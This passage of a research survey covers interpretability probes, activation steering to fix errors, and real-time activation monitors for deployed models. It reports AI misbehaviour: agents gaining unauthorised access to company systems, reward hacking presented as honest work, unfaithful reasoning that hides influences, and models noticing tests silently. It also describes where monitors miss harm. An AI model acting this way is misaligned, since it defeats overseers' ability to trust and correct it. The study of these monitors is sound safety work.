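Later layers may also undo part of a change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler explanation than the model reacting to damage. They argue that some later components oppose a signal all the time, so removing the signal also removes that opposition.

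They studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team scaled the signal from these neurons by a factor λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a typical later component to the correct verdict then followed a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ

Here b is the component's contribution without the signal, and γ is its response to the signal. Take a component with b = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. Normally it contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which works against the correct verdict. With the signal gone, it contributes +0.5. Anyone who compared only those two runs would think the component had responded to the loss by repairing the model. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 counteracted the signal in this way, 16 reinforced it, and 13 showed no reliable response.

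Steering that strengthens a signal would presumably strengthen its counterweights too, which would reduce the effect of steering. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this, because they only weakened or reversed the signal. They also chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other components. If counterweights respond in proportion to the signal, they would usually shrink the effect of steering without cancelling it exactly.

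A change strong enough to survive all this may damage cases that were already right. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected errors planted in a model's context with an AUROC above 0.98 but couldn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer. One repair triggered by the probe broke correct chains of thought nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones. Another, called branch-and-pick, fixed more than it broke in all five models tested. Von Recum's team found that models often recover from a planted error without help, so a repair that responds to every detected error will also interfere with reasoning that would have succeeded.

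### Missed hazards in 400 clinical cases

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest direct test of whether interpretability tools can help fix the failures they detect, though it concerns missed hazards in 400 clinical cases rather than fake reasoning. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged each case and found hazards in 144.

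Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), while linear probes on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of up to 0.982. The other model, Steerling-8B, flagged 51 (35%). Steerling is a concept bottleneck model that estimates how strongly each of 33,732 medical concepts applies to a text and lets users change those estimates.

The team tried four ways of correcting the misses:

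- Concept steering set the 20 Steerling concepts most associated with a type of hazard to chosen values.
- Feature steering used a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer. It held the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average level in correctly flagged cases.
- Activation patching, as the team used the term, took Qwen's average activations for flagged hazards, subtracted those for missed hazards, and added the result at layer 22.
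- Truthfulness separator vector (TSV) steering added the same kind of difference at layer 23.

| Method, at its best reported strength | Misses fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| TSV steering | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

(The figures for concept steering cover only the cases written by the physician.)

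Concept steering did more harm than good. The setting in the table switched off hazard concepts, but switching off random concepts fixed more misses (26 of 85) and lost 29 of 47 correct detections. Both results look like the effect of disturbing the model. The concepts may hardly influence Steerling's output, since 99.92% of its estimates were below 0.01.

Feature steering changed no result in either direction, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, which is possible, but the sparse autoencoder was also poor. It had 16,384 features but was trained on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature. On average, 1,455 features were active at once, so probably few of them isolated a single idea. The steering may also have been too weak to affect the results, or the code may have failed to apply it.

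The last two methods are nearly identical, so the study effectively compares three approaches. These two also avoid the mistake of steering along x. Flagged and missed hazards both have x = 1 in the two-number model, so subtracting one average from the other cancels x and leaves only y. If Qwen were as simple as the two-number model, steering along this difference would fix every miss. In Qwen, it left three-quarters of the misses uncorrected, which suggests that different misses need different changes.

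The effect of TSV steering depended heavily on its strength. At a strength of 1, it fixed five misses and lost five correct detections, while a random vector fixed seven and lost seven. The result in the table comes from a strength of 10, where the team didn't finish the random-vector control. At a strength of 5, TSV steering gained a net ten detections and a random vector lost a net six, so the effect at 10 is probably real.

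### When does the best method help?

TSV steering raised the number of flagged hazards from 65 to 80. Whether it would help another model depends on how many hazards that model misses to begin with. If the model misses a share m, steering every hazard case changes the share it flags by

0.241m − 0.062(1 − m)

Steering produces a net gain only if m, the share of hazards the model misses, is above 0.062 / (0.241 + 0.062), or about 20%. Qwen missed 55%, so steering helped. If a model missed only 100 of 1,000 hazards, steering at the same rates would fix 24 of the misses but lose about 55 of the 900 correct detections.

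A better model might respond differently to steering, so 20% is only a guide. Both the calculation and the team's comparison of the four methods also leave out harmless cases. A vector that makes the model more likely to flag any message as hazardous would fix misses but also cause false alarms. Only 6% of the real messages contained a hazard, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate could outweigh the benefit.

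### How wide is the gap?

Much of the apparent gap between Qwen's probes and its answers may come from how the team scored the answers. A parser searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". But the prompt presented each message as coming from a care coordinator, so Qwen often wrote about the patient in the third person. An answer that recommended contacting the patient's healthcare provider counted as a miss. A looser parser raised Qwen's baseline from 45% to 73%.

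Basu and colleagues argue that the strict parser doesn't bias their steering results, because it scored steered and unsteered answers the same way. But if the looser parser is right, about half of the 79 misses were scored wrongly. Some of the 19 corrections could then be changes of wording, from advice about the patient to advice addressed to the patient. With 27% of hazards missed, the formula above gives a net gain of only about two hazards in every hundred.

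The paper also describes a gap of 53 percentage points, which is 98.2% AUROC minus 45.1% sensitivity. These measures aren't directly comparable, because AUROC measures how well cases are ranked, while sensitivity is the share of hazards flagged at one cut-off. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The best probe classified 96% of all cases correctly, and Qwen's answers, under the strict parser, were correct in 70%. That gap of 26 points is still large, but it is about half the one the paper describes.

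The probes may also have detected where each case came from rather than whether it was dangerous. Hazards made up 66% of the written cases but only 6% of the real messages, so a detector that used only the source of each case would do well. Based on the paper's table of cases, its AUROC would be about 0.83. If one hazard and one harmless case are picked at random, the hazard is a written case and the harmless one a real message 67.3% of the time (132/144 × 188/256), and the detector ranks these pairs correctly. In another 30.5% of pairs, both cases come from the same source, and the detector does no better than chance. The AUROC is therefore 0.673 + 0.305/2.

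The probes' 0.982 is well above that, so they detected more than the source. But they already reached 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of what they detected was probably close to the wording of the messages. If so, Qwen may have failed to act on clues that it had never combined into a judgement about danger. A probe trained and tested only on the written cases would better estimate what the model had worked out.

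### Detecting hard problems instead of bad reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied a similar question using written solutions to math problems. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B predicted whether a solution was wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence was far less useful, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Steering the model away from the probe's error direction raised accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, and the strongest steering lowered it by 6 points.

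The probe didn't help choose between solutions either. The team generated 12 solutions for each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave the right answer on 62% of problems, compared with 75% for a majority vote, although 88% of problems had at least one right solution among the 12.

The probe may have learned mostly to recognise hard problems. When the team compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the probe's average scores differed by only 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. Knowing that a problem is hard is useful for deciding when to ask for help, but it doesn't show which of 12 attempts to trust or which step to change.

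Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but one of their results counts against this. Subtracting the error direction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems it sometimes solved. All of that model's scores in the experiment match multiples of one-fifteenth, so the gain may be seven problems solved instead of five. That is too small to overturn the conclusion, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

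Sometimes the model lacks what it would need to answer correctly. A steering vector for truthfulness can't supply the name of a river the model never learned, for example. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models that had given false answers to trivia questions, and corrected none of the answers. Their probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and they steered at only one layer and one position, so a better method might have corrected some.

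### What the successful repairs have in common

Other researchers argue that interpretability already leads to useful repairs. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) cite methods that edit a fact stored in a model's weights, and a robot-learning project that identified harmful training examples and achieved leading results with only 33% of the original data. They concede that such successes are a small fraction of the literature. They think the field mainly lacks standards rather than methods, and that a repair should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work in more than one setting, and leave unrelated behaviour alone.

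These are good standards, and the study by Basu's team falls short of them because it didn't test whether a safety reminder in the prompt would have helped Qwen more than steering did. The standards are also hard to meet. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. Several of their successes change a model's weights or training data, so they don't contradict the poor results from changing activations during use.

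*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, although the two papers share two authors. It describes a concept bottleneck model that assessed arthritis from knee X-rays and did significantly better once medical experts had corrected its output. In another project, Sieve, researchers improved a model's results on coding tasks involving regular expressions (patterns used to search text) by adjusting the features for them. But the paper warns that changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. One feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

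The X-ray model and Steerling are both concept bottleneck models. In the X-ray model, the concepts constrained the prediction, so correcting them could change the output, but Steerling's output seems to have depended little on its concepts. The experts also corrected information that the X-ray model had got wrong, whereas the physicians in Basu's study didn't correct individual concepts.

Outside information also explains much of the best success rate for steering by hand. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for steering CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words printed over a picture led CLIP to the wrong label. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted its label towards a lower-status job. The participants could see which features had contributed most to the label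 and turn each one up or down. All eight corrected both errors, in about two attempts on average.

But the tool showed participants the true label, and they could keep adjusting features until CLIP produced it. Labarta and colleagues call the perfect score a ceiling effect. One participant got the answer "banana" by turning up features related to bananas. Another corrected the printed-word error without having identified what was wrong. The study shows that people can use steering to test what a feature does, but not that they repaired the model, because each correction applied to a single image. Several participants worried that their changes would affect other features or fail on other images.

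A repair needs no outside help if every case requires the same change. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. The model merely favoured "yes" too strongly in every case. In the two-number model, this is as if y ranked the messages nearly correctly but was too high for each one.

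Moving the cut-off by one fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without changing the activations. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect. Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing the output scores with a probe as a first test for hidden knowledge. If the output scores already rank the cases well, the problem is the cut-off. If only the probe ranks them well, a repair has to change the model's internals. If neither does, as on a navigation task that was too long for the model, there is nothing to recover. The test suits yes-or-no answers and would be harder to apply to free text like that in the clinical study.

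When only a probe ranks the cases well, the repair has to differ from case to case. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) introduces a method that does this, called KAPPA. It finds the part of the residual stream that encodes the right option and the part that determines the model's choice, then adjusts the activations so that the two agree. In the two-number model, this means setting y from x for each message instead of adding the same amount for every message. KAPPA improved accuracy more than existing methods that intervene while the model is running. It works because the activations already contain the answer and a multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers to encode.

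Getting a model to mention a hint takes much the same change whatever the question. Steering could do this in one model, though its answers remained just as dependent on the hint. Correcting a wrong answer takes a change that depends on the question. A probe may detect that the model took a triangle's perimeter of 33 from the user, but that signal contains no information about the correct answer, 30.

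## What would it take to use these methods in deployed systems?

Steering failed to correct about three-quarters of the hazards Qwen missed, so a practical system would use activations mainly to decide which answers need more attention. It would read the activations while the model writes, turn them into a score, and choose how to respond when the score passes a threshold. AI companies already run such systems, but those they have described are meant to detect other problems, such as harmful requests.

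### From activations to a response

To monitor the response to the user who asks for the perimeter of the 5-12-13 triangle and adds that the answer is 33, the software running the model copies activations from one or more layers as the model writes and passes them to a probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes such a setup built for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The probe reads one layer and carries forward a summary of 128 numbers, which it updates at every token. Scoring the hundred-thousandth token therefore takes no more work than scoring the tenth. In the paper's speed tests, each token reached the user only after the probe had scored it, so a system could stop a response before the user saw the flagged part.

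The attention probes that Boppana's team used can also run this way, because a program can keep running totals of the numerator and denominator of each probe's weighted average.

The score should measure different things for different faults. For performative reasoning, the system could compare the probe's prediction of the answer with a text monitor's, which requires running a second language model. It could also use a probe trained to recognise performative steps directly, like the one in ProFIL. For rationalisation, it would need something like Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe, which estimates whether a hint changed the answer.

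The response also has to fit the fault. Stopping early would only give the user 33 sooner. Running the model again without the user's suggestion would probably produce 30, and the difference would show that the suggestion had changed the answer. A warning would leave the user to work out which answer was right. A person could calculate the perimeter, but that is the most expensive option and only makes sense for a small share of answers.

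### What developers run

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind probes that Google uses in public versions of Gemini. The probes they studied read the user's prompt, not the model's reasoning, and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The team also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the rest. For a probe score s and two thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, the rule is:

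- s ≤ τ₁: treat the prompt as harmless
- τ₁ < s < τ₂: ask the language model
- s ≥ τ₂: treat the prompt as harmful

One such cascade did better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, made from a smaller Claude model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system ran for a month as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

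OpenAI's internal monitoring is closer to the full design. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), it starts with activation probes, then moves through a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent and an automated investigation to a human response. The monitoring targets misalignment and unauthorised actions by agents. Either could involve fake reasoning, but an agent can also break a rule while accurately describing what it is doing.

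The same is true of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect it in real time. Reward hacking is related to fake reasoning because a cheating model may present its result as honest work. But a probe for cheating wouldn't catch Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, where the answer was right and only the description of the method was wrong.

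The closest match to deployed use is Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit used the method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The team did not use it to monitor answers as users received them. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so. Like an unmentioned hint, this is an influence missing from the text. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding but did not require the descriptions to be true, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

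None of these live systems targets fake reasoning. The parts exist, but researchers and companies have tested them on different problems:

| Part of the system | For fake reasoning | For other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring activations | Research on open models | Public versions of Gemini; OpenAI's internal monitoring |
| Checking flagged cases again | Separate experiments | Anthropic's second classifier; OpenAI's reviewer and agents |
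| Stopping the response | Research on early exit | Blocking harmful exchanges |
| Running the model again | Research, mainly to label data | Research on controlling agents |
| Sending the case to a person | Still a proposal | OpenAI's internal monitoring |

### How often would a flag be right?

Suppose a detector catches 90% of answers with fake reasoning and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The share of its flags that are right depends on how common fake reasoning is. For 10,000 answers:

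| | 10% have fake reasoning | 1% have fake reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 450 of 9,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 900 / 1,350 = 67% | 90 / 585 = 15% |

In the second case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct. A stricter threshold can achieve that, but it misses more cases. Alfano and colleagues' looser setting detected 94.1% of sessions that contained harmful material and flagged 5.44% of harmless ones. Their stricter setting detected 80.2% and flagged 0.98%. If 1% of sessions were harmful, the stricter setting would raise the share of correct flags from 15% to 45% but miss about three times as many harmful sessions.

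The false-alarm rate also changes with the traffic, so a developer would have to measure it on its own users' sessions. The team chose the looser threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in its validation data. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless sessions from deployment data, and 19% of harmless sessions from one supplier of simulated attacks, though the last figure is uncertain because the sample was small.

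A second check can remove many false alarms. If it kept 90% of the correct flags in the 1% case and rejected 95% of the false ones, about 81 correct flags and 25 false alarms would remain, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. Google and Anthropic each use a language model that reads the text as the second check. That would work poorly here because fake reasoning looks fine in the text.

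Rerunning the model would be a better check for fake reasoning. The system could remove the user's suggestion, or reverse a comparison as Arcuschin's team did, and see whether the answer changed. Checking all 585 flagged answers once would add about 6% to the number of answers generated, but answers vary by chance, so each check would need several runs. The system also has to know what to remove. It can easily find a user's opinion in a prompt, but it can't remove a bias from training this way because the bias isn't in the prompt.

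Which column of the table is closer to reality depends on how fake reasoning is defined. According to the probe, R1's answer was already fixed at the start of 41% of MMLU chains, whereas no model in Arcuschin's study gave contradictory answers on more than 13% of question pairs. A developer would need separate estimates for each fault and each kind of use.

### Monitoring over a long task

An agent's session may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with no fixed list of answers for a probe to predict. Monitoring it means tracking a score over time and deciding which changes matter.

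In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sequence of a probe's scores over the text, which they call a probe trajectory, is more informative than a single score. They trained probes on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to predict from the prompt and chain of thought whether the final response would be harmful. Probes that read only the latest token gave erratic scores, which moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.925 for probes that kept the strongest signals from all the text so far.

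The team then trained a second classifier on features of each trajectory, such as its trend, how much it fluctuated and where it ended. This helped most where the original probe was weak. In the 34 combinations of training data, test and model where the probe scored below 0.70, the AUROC rose by 0.217 on average.

Some of those weak probes ranked cases backwards, which makes the gain look larger than it is. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on one test, fitting the second classifier to examples from the same source raised the AUROC from 0.307 to 0.933. Anyone with those labelled examples could have reached 0.693 just by reversing the probe's ranking. The trajectory still added 0.24, a good result but much less than the apparent gain of 0.63.

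The most relevant test covers responses that were harmful even though the chain of thought looked safe. These made up 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and test. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the ordinary probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of them, and the trajectory classifier had no statistically significant advantage. If the detection rate in the earlier example is lowered from 90% to 40%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 67% to 47% when fake reasoning is common, and from 15% to 7% when it is rare. A safe-looking chain before a harmful response isn't quite the same as fake reasoning, but in both cases the text contains no warning for the monitor to detect.

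Results for mathematical errors were weaker. A classifier trained on one set of competition problems lost 18.7 points of AUROC on GSM8K's word problems, although one trained on GSM8K lost only 3.3 points on the competition problems. Predictions were also nearly as good after the first 5% of the chain as at the end. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this as a sign that faulty reasoning becomes unstable almost immediately, but the classifier may just as well have learned to recognise hard problems, as Yuan's probe also seemed to do.

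A monitor for long sessions isn't much use to the person reviewing them if it can't show where the harm occurred. Training probes on labels for each part of a session helps with this. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk as harmful or harmless. They compared probes trained on these labels with probes trained on a single label for the whole session. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.641 to 0.900. The single-label probes were slightly better at telling which sessions contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947.

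The same approach could work for fake reasoning, with a label for each decision, such as which file to change or whether a test result is good enough. But while a language model can label harmful text by reading it, labelling a decision as performative or rationalised requires a forced answer or a comparison run. Alfano's team trained on more than a million labelled chunks, and accuracy was still improving. Matching that number for fake reasoning would take at least a million extra runs.

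Even with so much training data, the probe often flagged harmful sessions late. At the looser setting, the first chunk it flagged came after the first harmful chunk in 795 of 2,828 harmful sessions, and it flagged nothing in another 168. An agent that can delete files or send messages may do damage before the probe flags it.

### Access, upkeep and cost

People who use a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT receive its text but not its activations, so they can plant hints or reverse questions but can't run a probe unless the developer runs it and shares the score. People who run an open model themselves can read its activations. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open reasoning model, and steering it in the middle of its reasoning. Alfano's team provides instructions for adding its probe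 to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that many organisations use to run open models.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so updating the model may make the probe unreliable. Retraining a probe that detects harmful requests is fairly simple because the labels depend only on the text. Alfano's team ran recorded sessions through Beam to get the activations, including sessions that other models had written. After an update, the team could run the same sessions through the new version and keep the labels.

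Labels for fake reasoning don't carry over easily from one version of a model to the next. Written steps that one version needs to reach an answer may be unnecessary for the next, which may reach it immediately. A developer would have to repeat the forced answers and comparison runs to make new labels for each version. Even if the old probe still ranked cases correctly, its threshold could be wrong, as happened with the probe in *Honesty Is a Race*.

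A detector that needs no labelled examples would reduce this work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text, choosing each one by what activates it and what it adds to the output. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. If there are neurons that respond to fake reasoning, a developer could use them as a temporary detector while retraining a probe.

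A probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter monitor takes about 8 billion operations per token.

Running the probe in a busy service adds more overhead. When Alfano's team ran it on the same four processors as Beam, with 64 people using the model at once, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20% because this setup used a quarter more hardware. Stopping idle reasoning early could offset some of the overhead on easy questions, while a text monitor or repeated runs would add to it.

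### What a flag should tell the user

Developers shouldn't present a flag for performative reasoning as a sign that the answer is wrong, since idle reasoning can accompany a correct one. Boppana and colleagues say they don't mean "performative" as an accusation of deception. They add that a model may be right to keep reasoning when it is already confident, if accuracy is all that matters. On the Python question, for example, further reasoning corrected a confident early answer.

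The flag means that the written steps are poor evidence for how the model reached its answer, even if a user finds no mistake in them. But if a system attached a warning to 41% of recall questions, most of them answered correctly, people would soon stop reading the warnings. A developer could instead use the flag to shorten responses, and keep warnings for answers that seem to depend on something the text doesn't mention.

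Those warnings should be specific enough for the user to act on. "Without your suggestion, the model answered 30" identifies the influence and gives the user another answer to check, while "This reasoning may be unfaithful" does neither. A user who asked for a perimeter can then add up the sides, and a programmer can run tests, so neither has to rely on the probe. A flag is most valuable when the answer can't be checked quickly, as with a forecast or an assessment of a patient's symptoms.

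Users also need to know what the absence of a flag means. If 10% of answers have fake reasoning and the detector catches 90% of them, about 1.2% of the unflagged answers still have it. If the detector catches 40%, 6.6% of the unflagged answers do. Users who take the absence of a flag as approval would trust many of those fake chains of thought more than they did before.

### Records and accountability

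Finding out why an AI system did something is harder if its reasoning is hidden or unreliable. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, November 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not gain capability at the expense of scrutability. It opens with incidents from that summer, including one in which OpenAI agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A record of the agents' actions can show which systems they entered, but to learn what they were trying to achieve, investigators would look first at the chain of thought.

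That record may shrink. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI was exploring a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Probes could still read such a model's activations, but many tests for fake reasoning compare activations with text, and they would have less text to use. A model that writes no reasoning can't fake any, but that wouldn't help someone investigating an incident.

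Many of these checks therefore require the text to stay open to inspection, but that doesn't make the text true. An investigator who trusts a rationalised chain of thought, whether it seems to incriminate the model or clear it, could blame the wrong cause. Investigators would also need a way to test the text, which depends on what the developer has kept. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must preserve.

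Storing every activation would take a lot of space. One layer of Beam produces 5,120 numbers per token. At two bytes each, a typical session of 19,000 tokens would fill nearly 200 megabytes for that layer alone. A developer could instead keep the full text, including hidden reasoning, and the exact version of the model. Investigators could then run the text through the model again to recover the activations, and apply probes that didn't exist at the time of the incident.

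In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The category includes systems that sort job applications or decide which emergency patients to treat first. To a degree that suits the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
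- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Articles 19 and 26 also require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

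Article 14 doesn't require a system to show a chain of thought, prove that one is faithful, or run a probe. A hospital could comply in other ways, such as by having a nurse assess each patient independently. But if the nurse only reads the model's reasoning and checks that it makes sense, fake reasoning defeats the oversight. A convincing argument for the wrong priority would encourage the automation bias that the article warns about, and the nurse would have no reason to press the stop button.
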